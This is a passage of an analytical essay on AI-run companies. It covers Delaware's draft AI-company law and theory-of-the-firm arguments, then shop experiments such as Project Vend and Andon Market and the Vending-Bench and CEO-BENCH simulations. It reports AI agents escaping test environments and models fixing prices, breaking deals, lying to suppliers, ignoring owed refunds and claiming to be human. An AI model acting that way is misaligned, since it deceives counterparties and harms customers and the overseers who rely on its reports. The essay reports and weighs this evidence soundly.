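where $A$ is the company's assets, $L$ is its liabilities, including uncertain ones, and $M$ is a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. If $M$ is $50,000, the shop passes before the fires, since $150,000 is more than $50,000. Afterwards it needs assets of more than $450,000, so the member has to contribute just over $300,000. Section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this duty, and the cyclists are creditors.

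Read literally, the duty to add capital would cancel much of the owner's limited liability. A court might conclude that the legislature didn't mean this, especially since section 81-303 says that the member isn't liable "by way of contribution or otherwise". Even if the court enforced the duty, it would fall on the member, Marta's LLC, which might have very little money.

| Outcome | Cyclists receive | Shortfall |
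|---|---|---|
| The member must add capital and can afford to | $400,000 | none |
| The member must add capital but has only $60,000 | $210,000 | $190,000 |
| The court puts limited liability first | $150,000 | $250,000 |

In the second case, the cyclists could try to hold Marta herself liable, but they would need an ordinary legal ground for piercing her LLC's veil or finding her personally at fault. Applicants to the sandbox must also prove that they are adequately capitalized. No later section requires the member to stay adequately capitalized, though the committee could make this a condition of approval.

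The draft also appears to contain a mistake. Section 81-704 requires the AIC to reimburse its member for many costs of being sued as a member, and the exceptions don't include the duty to add capital. If the cyclists sued Marta's LLC and forced it to contribute $300,000, the LLC could apparently ask the AIC to pay the money back.

Delaware's draft would still protect these victims better than Argentina's article 14, which adds nothing to the company's own assets. How much better depends on which reading a court preferred and on who could be a member. Requiring the member to hold insurance, or the humans behind it to guarantee its contributions, would make the protection much more reliable.

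### No limit on political spending

The 36-page Delaware draft does not mention elections, campaign donations or lobbying. An AIC would have the power to do anything "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose. An AIC that sells bicycle lights could plausibly argue that lobbying against a battery-safety rule is convenient for selling them. Since an AIC would not have to seek a profit, a founder could also propose one whose main purpose was political advocacy.

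Officials would have some indirect control, because the committee could reject such an application, attach conditions to it, or end a test that it considered contrary to public policy or harmful to the state. Whether it could use these powers because it disliked a company's political spending is partly a constitutional question. An AIC could also avoid the issue by paying its profits to its member, and the member could then make the donation. Section 81-406 allows such payments while the company remains adequately capitalized.

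Officials could use the AI's log to see where the money went, but Section 8011 exempts the records that companies submit to the sandbox from Delaware's public-records law. A journalist who suspected an AI was directing a lobbying campaign would therefore have to rely on whatever disclosure other laws require.

### The critics and the January session

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that AI-run companies could do. He hoped that officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox, but didn't think the proposal made this clear. The draft supports his concern. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, but approval depends only on whether they would protect their counterparties, such as the bicycle shops, if the trial failed. They would not have to show that they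 would protect other people, such as the cyclists whose garages burned.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that Delaware is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The presumptions about knowledge and intent support her reply because they make the company easier to sue. Hoffman's worry is still reasonable as long as the member can be an LLC with little money of its own.

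WHYY also raised recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI sandbox subcommittee, answered that those agents had escaped technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while the state's sandbox is a legal framework.

The distinction is correct, but it isn't very reassuring. An AIC would trade with real businesses, so its AI would already be outside any sealed environment. If officials ordered the company to close, someone would still have to stop the AI. The draft requires the applicant to swear that it can stop the AI and to describe its emergency measures, but it doesn't require a demonstration. Executives at Norm Ai, Delaware's partner in the project, concede in background material that the behaviour of AI agents may not be fully predictable in all situations.

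Governor Matt Meyer has rejected calls to slow down. He told a radio call-in show that AI-run companies are coming and that Delaware should start with "some loose regulation" and human control. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

Legislators are expected to take up the draft when they return in January. Because it imposes a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members in each house, so a fairly small group could block it. State Senator Stephanie Hansen, a Democrat, has said the escapes give her "a lot of pause".

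## Whether AI-managed companies would outcompete human-managed ones

The Argentine and Delaware bills would let AI-run companies trade, but these companies will gain much economic power only if they earn more than their rivals or reinvest more of what they earn. Economists have studied this question using the theory of the firm, which tries to explain why companies exist and what limits their growth. Its main parts lead to different conclusions about AI.

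### Orders, contracts and owners

In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because markets are expensive to use. The business school IMD gives the example of buying yarn, which means finding a spinner, haggling over every yard, and hiring a lawyer to write a contract for each afternoon's work. An employer avoids most of this by telling an employee what to do. But supervising employees also costs money, so a company stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost as much as paying an outsider to do it.

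Suppose an outside warehouse would pack the orders for Marta's bicycle-light shop for $d$ less a year than her own staff. If using the market costs her $M$ in searching, negotiating and checking, and supervising her own packers costs $I$, she should keep the work in-house when

$$M - I > d.$$

With $M$ at $12,000, $I$ at $6,000 and $d$ at $3,000, she keeps the work in-house. If AI cuts only the cost of supervision by three-quarters, $M - I$ rises to $10,500 and she has more reason to keep it. If AI cuts both costs by three-quarters, $M - I$ falls to $1,500 and she should hire the warehouse. So even when AI helps managers and markets in equal proportion, companies outsource more, because the specialist's lower price matters more once the other costs are small.

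In explaining why some market dealings are so expensive, Oliver Williamson stressed opportunism and investments that one party tailors to another. If a battery maker pays $50,000 for a mould that fits only Marta's lights, she can demand a lower price for the batteries, because the maker can't use the mould for any other customer. A maker who expects this won't buy the mould, but a company that made both the batteries and the lights would. This is the hold-up problem that Carvalho expects AI suppliers to exploit.

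Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that opportunism may matter less once machines carry out most transactions. This isn't obvious, because an AI agent instructed to maximise the shop's profits has as much reason as Marta to take advantage of the battery maker, and embarrassment won't restrain it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts that the cost of switching away from a company's core record-keeping systems will hold large parts of a business together, even when separate agents do the work.

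In a 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied managers who serve themselves. A manager who owns the whole business and spends $1,000 of its money on a nicer office loses $1,000. If she owns a tenth of it, she loses $100 and the other owners lose $900. The other owners pay to monitor her, she may spend money to reassure them, and some of the waste continues anyway. Jensen and Meckling called the total "agency costs".

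An AI manager has no personal use for perks such as a nicer office. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that most humans dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI that doesn't shirk. But they compare training an AI to writing a contract that can't cover every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what the trained AI is trying to achieve. Marta would know what to look for in a human manager's expense claims, but she might not notice if an AI she had told to increase sales was doing so by offering refunds the shop couldn't afford.

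Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the same gaps in contracts. In their theory, an asset's owner decides what happens to it when the contract doesn't cover the situation, and people invest more in assets they will control. If Marta's contract doesn't cover what happens when the AI developer retires her model, the developer decides as its owner, so she would be unwise to spend a lot on fitting her shop around it. A company that owns its model doesn't face that risk, so on this part of the theory, AI developers and firms rich enough to train their own systems have an advantage over AI-run companies that rent theirs.

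### The case for giant companies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, January 2025) that future AI systems that can do nearly anything a human can would remove most of the limits on a company's size. Google's chief executive can't oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports from about 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could replace all the managers with copies of itself and then absorb what each copy had learned.

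Patel draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies are made of people, who can't be copied. A company made of software could copy a successful team, or its entire organisation, into a new industry. By Coase's logic, lower internal coordination costs should then make companies larger.

Large companies could also afford to spend more on making good decisions. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing power for its AI chief executive. A better decision is worth more to a larger business, but the computing needed to reach it may not cost more. If $1 million of computing raises annual profits by 1%, it pays for itself within a year at any company that earns more than $100 million a year. For Marta's shop, which earns $30,000, a 1% increase is worth $300.

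Hadfield and Koh add two more mechanisms. First, AI agents produce data as they work, and a company can use the data to improve every copy of an agent at once, so the company with the most business may improve fastest. The second mechanism concerns the range of a company's activities. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge or split, and the economy shifts suddenly from many specialists to a few giants once the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one firm falls low enough. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have power over prices, and that such power doesn't always harm consumers.

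Patel gives his forecast a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also doubts that one company would absorb the whole economy, because internal plans drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them. His claim that copies of a model would have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" depends on the copies exchanging their internal representations directly.

Today's groups of AI agents mostly pass messages to each other, and they lose information when they do. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the drawbacks of each exchange, including the work of handing off and checking, details that summaries leave out, and gradual changes in meaning. If each handoff preserved 95% of the relevant details, ten handoffs would preserve only about 60%. Adding agents helps only while the gains from specialisation and parallel work outweigh these drawbacks. Coase made a similar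 argument about employees.

### The case for smaller ones

AI agents could cheaply search for suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once and negotiate without tiring. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, therefore expect large shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy. *The Headless Firm* concludes that the efficient size of a company may shrink.

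*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting or law. Customers used to pay for the whole bundle because connecting parts from several sellers was too much trouble. If an agent can connect them, customers will pay only for the parts that remain hard to assemble, and the company that sold the bundle will lose the rest of its business.

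The internet had a similar effect. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, cites a study of France in the 2000s, in which companies that got broadband spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. The study is better evidence than a thought experiment, but Smith warns against assuming that AI will be the internet "only more so", because AI also makes deception easier. A fraudster can use it to invent a payroll company with a website and satisfied customers, then take the money and disappear. If checking a supplier requires an expensive model, using markets could cost more.

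Smith is also unsure whether AI agents would stay the same over time. A human contractor who was competent and honest in March will probably still be so in June, but a supplier may have switched to a new version of its AI by then, which customers would have to check again. Large companies could avoid this by doing the work internally. Smith suggests that the economy might split into a great many one-person businesses and a few enormous companies. This seems more plausible than every industry shifting the same way, since trust matters much more when buying brake parts than when buying a logo.

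*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI start-ups had 25% fewer workers and flatter hierarchies, but the INSEAD summary of the study reports comparable valuations. Investors therefore thought the smaller workforces were creating about as much value, although enthusiasm for AI may have inflated those valuations.

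*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that start-ups where ChatGPT could do more of the work cut staff within two quarters of its release, then grew faster. Venture capitalists made smaller and more frequent investments, which helped more companies to form. The study did not look at AI-managed companies. It suggests that AI helps small teams compete, but not that a team does better with no human in charge.

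### When rivals rent the same manager

An AI-run company will mostly compete with human-managed companies that rent the same models. It would have a clear advantage over a company that used no AI, but it will rarely face one. Chatterji and colleagues point out that any business one founder can build with many AI workers, another founder can build too. They expect the differences between companies to come from internal data, how well each company reorganises itself, and perhaps access to computing power. Established companies have more data and closer relationships with AI developers, while new ones have no old procedures to replace.

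Renting the same model might protect companies' profits rather than erode them. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. They also suggest that a developer could sell agents that are good at keeping prices high. In such a market, AI-run companies would grow richer at their customers' expense without being more efficient, and so would human-managed companies that used the same pricing software.

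Whether an AI-run company can beat a human-managed one with the same tools depends on what the human adds. Suppose an AI makes the right decision 80 times out of 100, and a human reviewer corrects 30% of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 5% of its good decisions. She fixes six decisions and spoils four, so the company gets 82 right. If the AI improves to 95 out of 100 and she doesn't improve, she fixes one or two decisions and spoils nearly five, so the company would do better without her. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong with similar reasoning, in which whoever corrects the most errors for each one they introduce should decide last. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than humans and AI together.

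The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which favours the AI. A reviewer who spoils a dozen adverts but stops the shop from buying batteries that start fires is worth several times her salary. The best arrangement may be for a human-managed company to let an AI make the routine decisions and keep people for the exceptions. Chatterji and colleagues trace this approach to Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors, who said he left routine matters to others and worked on exceptions. Such a company would be nearly as fast as an AI-run rival, as long as someone could tell which decisions were the exceptions.

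Copying managers also means copying their mistakes. Imagine a chain of 100 shops in which each manager has a 2% chance each year of approving dangerous batteries. If 100 people decide separately, about two shops a year will buy them, and the other 98 can cover the damages. If 100 copies of one AI see the same information and reason in the same way, there is a 2% chance each year that every shop buys them. The expected number of bad purchases is the same, but the second chain has about a one-in-three chance of being ruined within 20 years. It could reduce this risk by using several different models, although it would then lose some of the easy coordination that Patel expects from copies. (If its rivals all rent the same model, they may fail in the same year, and the chain won't lose ground to them.)

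Some things that a business needs won't become cheap just because intelligence does. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that work done with AI may also be an action that somebody has to defend and take responsibility for. For example, a bicycle retailer that asks for a safety certificate wants it signed by an engineer who could lose her licence if it is false. Marta's AI can hire such an engineer, so this requirement raises the company's costs but doesn't keep it out of the market, whereas a legal exclusion, like Delaware's for banking, does. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may eventually license AI agents to work in law or finance, which would remove part of the human-managed companies' advantage.

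The cost of supervising AI managers reduces the savings from using them. Patel thinks copying would end most conflicts of interest inside a company, but he makes a large exception for the one between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. If an AI manager costs an owner $10,000 a year and a human one costs $60,000, the AI appears to save $50,000. If a proper audit of the AI costs $30,000 more than supervising the human would, the saving falls to $20,000. The owner can keep the other $30,000 by skipping the audit. As long as disasters are rare, owners who do this will undercut the rest, and competition would then favour AI-run companies partly because their owners had stopped checking them.

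### How a lead compounds

A modest advantage can matter a great deal if it lasts. Suppose an AI-run group starts with a share $s_0$ of a sector and grows at a yearly rate $g$, while its rivals grow at a rate $k$. After $t$ years its share is

$$s_t = \frac{s_0(1+g)^t}{s_0(1+g)^t + (1-s_0)(1+k)^t}.$$

In the table, the group starts with 1% of the sector and its rivals grow at 8% a year. All of these rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

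| The AI-run group | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything and grows 15% a year | about 3% | 19% |
| Grows 50% a year | about 88% | over 99% |
| Grows 50% a year for five years, then 8% | about 5% | about 5% |
| Would grow 15%, but its owners take half the profits | 0.9% | 0.8% |

At 15% a year, an AI-run group would remain a minor competitor for decades, giving regulators plenty of time to notice it. At 50%, it would account for more than half the sector in about 14 years. People who disagree about how dangerous AI-run companies are may be disagreeing about which rate is more realistic, and the theory of the firm is not enough to determine which.

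How long the lead lasts is just as important. If rivals catch up after five years, the group stops at about 5%, even though it grew at 50% a year until then. An advantage that comes from a model competitors can also rent will probably be short-lived, but one that comes from data only the company collects might last much longer.

The formula is also too simple at high growth rates. Growth of 50% a year for 20 years would make the group more than 3,000 times larger and the whole sector about 38 times larger. Long before then, the group would have to take customers from its rivals, whose growth would fall below 8%. Governments could also intervene well before the group's share reached 88%, since competition authorities already review mergers and monopolies.

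### The company's money and the AI's

This growth doesn't make the AI richer, because the money belongs to the company and, through it, to the owners. If the owners take out half the profits each year, the group's growth falls from 15% to 7.5%, slightly below its rivals' rate, so it shrinks relative to them instead of growing. The owners therefore have to choose between spending the profits and keeping up with competitors that reinvest theirs.

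An ownerless company never faces that choice. Suppose every company in the sector earns a 15% return, and the human-owned ones pay out a little under half of it as dividends. They grow at 8% and the ownerless company at 15% (the first row of the table). It could reach 19% of the sector in 50 years without being any better at business than its rivals, as long as it kept finding investments with the same return.

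The ownerless company's share of the sector would overstate its share of society's wealth, however, because shareholders in competing firms can invest the dividends they don't spend in other companies. Their combined wealth may therefore grow nearly as fast as the ownerless company's, even while the firms that paid them lose market share.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes with a more extreme result. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If some machines tend to multiply faster than others, and market participants can't tell them apart, the economy eventually consists entirely of machines making machines, and people consume nothing. The model leaves out courts, taxes and owners who could intervene when their dividends stop.

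## How AI-run businesses have performed

It is unclear from theory how fast AI-run companies would grow, and there is only a short practical record. Most of it comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see where they fail, and from Anthropic, whose Claude models Andon Labs often uses. Both have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that the company's vision is "to automate everything", according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). But both have published many embarrassing failures, which makes their reports more credible than ordinary marketing.

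### A fridge in an office

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

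The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

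The second phase used newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and weekly losses largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius opened more machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. The report also doesn't give a total profit.

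Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company that uses one copy of a model to supervise another may therefore have much less protection than it appears to.

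Humans had to stop some of the agents' plans. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law bans, until an employee told them about the law. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius could not make payments, so a human had to approve its purchases. Project Vend is therefore evidence about an AI manager with a human veto.

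Less friendly customers did more damage. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters, whom Anthropic let test the system in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The business had started with $1,000, according to Futurism, and the agent's choices ruined it. Claudius's results in Anthropic's offices improved partly because customers there had grown tired of asking for discounts.

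### A shop with a lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. Luna decides what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

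Luna told a Sherwood News interviewer that it owned the store, but it doesn't. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with the permits, and employs and pays the two workers. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which is more than Luna's whole budget. The shop's survival until 2029 would therefore mostly show that Andon Labs kept paying for it.

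The early financial reports conflict. On 22 April the other co-founder, Axel Backlund, said Luna was making a profit, according to ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (2026). A day later Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000, according to a Ukrainian summary, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Backlund may have meant only that the shop sold its goods for more than they cost.

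The same summary includes Luna's estimate that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, which looks too low. Rent alone is about $250 a day. If Luna sells goods for twice what it paid, $500 in sales leaves $250 after the cost of the stock, which covers the rent but not the wages.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders seem to have been right. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One visit is weak evidence of how many customers the shop usually has, but no published accounts suggest that it has done better.

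Many of Luna's mistakes were ordinary. It ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision was reasonable, but Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reported that someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. A manager that forgets its own rules could easily treat two employees differently, and Andon Labs, as their legal employer, would have to defend any resulting lawsuit.

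Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. PYMNTS covered it enthusiastically in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but Distill Intelligence, a site that summarises company news, puts sales, not profit, at 44,000 Swedish kronor. Mona lost money on at least one event, which it held for publicity. Other people may be running online businesses with AI agents without publishing their accounts, so the ventures described here are probably not typical.

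### A simulated year of vending machines

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. At the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the record with $11,182.

Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Opus 5 made about 18% of that. The $63,000 is an estimate for a skilled player, not the score of a human who played the game, so the gap between Opus 5 and a typical human shopkeeper could be much smaller.

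Opus 5 set its record in the single-player test, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, although some reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, say it was competing against other models. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Competition therefore seems to have reduced Opus 5's final balance by more than a third, as we would expect if competition between rivals with similar abilities removes much of the gain.

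The three models could email one another and started to coordinate their prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed adds that Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, then offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

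It isn't clear that this behaviour increases profits. Opus 5 broke the most agreements and still finished behind Sol. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which suggests a trade-off. But the next model, Fable 5, went back to deceiving suppliers and also performed poorly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in a separate set of business simulations. An owner couldn't tell from profits alone whether an AI manager was behaving honestly.

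### A simulated start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models on running a fictional software company, a harder task than running a vending machine. The company started with $1 million in cash and no customers. Each model had 500 simulated days to set prices, buy adverts, fund research and negotiate with business customers. It had to infer how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from sales data and complaints. The score was the company's cash on the last day.

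Each model ran the company three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than they started with.

| Manager | Bankruptcies | Final cash, best run | Computing cost, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | $265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | $153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | $348 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | not given | $15.8 million | not given |

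The simple program, which used no language model, kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought more server capacity as usage grew. It beat every AI model, but it had an advantage in the comparison because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program and reported the best one. The result shows that a simple strategy could have made more money than the models did, but not that a simple program would have found that strategy unaided.

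Sol and Opus 4.8 reached their totals by growing early and then letting the business decline. Opus 4.8 had no customers midway through its best run, and Sol had none by day 420. The scoring rewards this because only the final cash counts. But a company building wealth over decades would need to keep its customers. Of the three most successful models, only Fable 5 kept theirs.

A high failure rate would not stop AI-run companies from accumulating wealth if someone could afford to start several of them and the successes were large enough. An investor who had put $3 million into Sol's three runs would have ended with $11.3 million, even though two of the three companies went bankrupt. Limited liability makes this gamble more attractive, because the failed companies' creditors bear part of the losses. But three runs in one simulated market are far too few to show that successes in real markets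 would be large enough.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests compared an AI manager with a human running the same business. Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than it would expect a human to do, but reported no results from a human-run fridge. Chen and colleagues compared their models with the simple program and with an estimated maximum of $2.2 billion. Nobody has published a comparison between Andon Market and a human-run boutique with the same rent and budget, so we don't know whether a person would have lost less.

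Profit after computing costs is also unknown for the real shops. In *CEO-BENCH*, computing cost less than $1 per simulated day, a negligible amount for a real software company. A real business would probably need more computing, since its AI would have to deal with every complaint and late delivery as it happened. Human labor is likely to be the larger expense. Andon Labs' engineers watch Luna, fix its tools and step in when something goes wrong, and the reports don't include what a shop would have to pay for that work.

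Simulations have become better at imitating dishonest suppliers. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who try to cheat and deliveries that never arrive. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the supplier, because the model may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. Their own simulation replaces most of the language model's judgments with fixed rules, which reduces the rival company to little more than a formula that raises customers' expectations.

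Neither simulation's published description mentions courts or regulators. Yet the agents in Project Vend twice proposed something illegal, and the models in Vending-Bench repeatedly fixed prices. A cartel whose members all keep to the agreement makes money in the simulation, but in the United States it could lead to large fines and to prison for the humans involved. The simulated profits therefore overstate what a law-breaking AI manager would earn, unless the authorities failed to detect the crime.

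The Arena matches also had different models compete, whereas real rivals may often rent the same model. The published matches don't show whether copies of one model would keep prices high together or undercut one another until none made a profit.

Petersson warns against dismissing the bad behaviour because it happened in a game. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a test from a real business. Five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 deceived people less often than its other recent models did. Both findings could be true, because Anthropic used its standard safety tests, while Andon Labs told the models to make money.

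### The chatbot with a fortune

An AI system can also become associated with wealth without running a business well. In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. That October, GOAT, a crypto token based on a vulgar meme that the chatbot kept posting about, had a market value of $413 million. Arkham (2024), a crypto data company, described Truth Terminal as the first AI millionaire and said it acted on its own in financial markets.

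A human made most of the decisions that mattered. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts before they appeared, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. He also set up its Bitcoin wallet, and Andreessen described the $50,000 as a research grant to both the chatbot and Ayrey, according to DL News. Ayrey said he controlled the wallet holding the chatbot's tokens, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Since a chatbot can't own property, Ayrey was probably their legal holder. He promised to move the wallet to a trust or a similar entity, and to leave the tokens alone until it had a transparent way of making decisions, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*.

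Humans still approved the transactions after Ayrey set up a foundation. In January 2025, he and a finance committee accepted an anonymous offer for some of Truth Terminal's Fartcoin, another token, and used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. The foundation could hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Its founders see the foundation as temporary and eventually want to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

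Almost all of the value came from speculation. After the sale, the wallet still held Fartcoin worth about $7.4 million, according to the crypto site CryptoRank, nearly 150 times Andreessen's grant. The tokens were worth only what the next buyer would pay, because they weren't shares in a business that sold anything. Part of GOAT's appeal was the belief that an AI was acting alone. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) reported that GOAT's price halved in a day when a spelling mistake made traders suspect that a human was writing the posts. The price partly recovered after Ayrey explained that language models make such mistakes too.

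The $413 million was the value of all GOAT tokens, most of which belonged to other people. The chatbot's holdings would have sold for less than their market price, because selling them all at once would have driven the price down. Ayrey and the committee knew this, and made the Fartcoin buyer agree not to resell in a way that would move the market. Still, the foundation could spend the proceeds from the holdings they did sell, and that money came from an AI system's fame rather than from skill at running a company.

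## How chartered companies turned trade into government

No AI-run business has yet earned enough to influence a government, so Milei and Harari both use the Dutch East India Company as a precedent. Milei wants Buenos Aires to be for AI "what Amsterdam was for the age of sail", according to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026). Harari replied, in extracts that La Nación printed, that Buenos Aires might instead become a new Batavia.

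The company had its largest office in Amsterdam and governed from Batavia, so the two men are describing different parts of the same business. It was a chartered company, meaning that a state created it by special grant. Its charter gave it a trade monopoly and some powers of government. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, began with fewer powers but eventually ruled much of India.

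### What the charters granted

In 1602 the Dutch Republic was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and several small Dutch companies were competing for the Asian trade. The historian Femme Gaastra explains in the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* that the government pushed these companies to merge because a single company could be used as a weapon in the war.

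The Dutch East India Company's charter gave the new company a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). Anyone else who sailed there could lose their ship and cargo. Within that area, the company could make treaties with local rulers in the government's name, build forts, keep soldiers, and appoint governors and judges.

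The States General, the Republic's parliament, kept some formal control over the company. The company's governors, judges and soldiers had to swear loyalty to both the States General and the company, and the States General had to approve the company's appointments. But the States General also had a stake in the company it was supposed to supervise. It invested the 25,000 pounds the company owed it for the charter and shared the profits and risks, so it gained when the company did.

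*The Rise of the Company-State*, a history website, notes that England's 1600 charter did not explicitly allow the East India Company to wage war or conduct diplomacy. In 1661 the company gained the right to raise its own ships and soldiers and to make or break peace, according to Inkstick's *The Company and the State*. It received Bombay in 1669 and could mint money from 1677. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* notes that the 1661 charter also let the company judge everyone who lived in its settlements, not just its employees.

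In *The Company-State*, Stern (2011) says he thinks the East India Company acted as a government from its early years. He therefore finds its rule less strange than the politician Thomas Babington Macaulay did. Stern quotes Macaulay, who in 1833 called it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should govern an empire. By the late 1680s, according to Peers's (2012) review of the book, the company was at war with Siam and with the ruler of Bengal. Its officials in Madras decided who could carry an umbrella, and it had given the city a mayor and twelve aldermen.

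Phillips and Sharman stress in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) how weak many of these company-states were. Linda Colley, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, writes that before 1750 the English company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers and depended on Indian rulers who generally refused to let it build forts.

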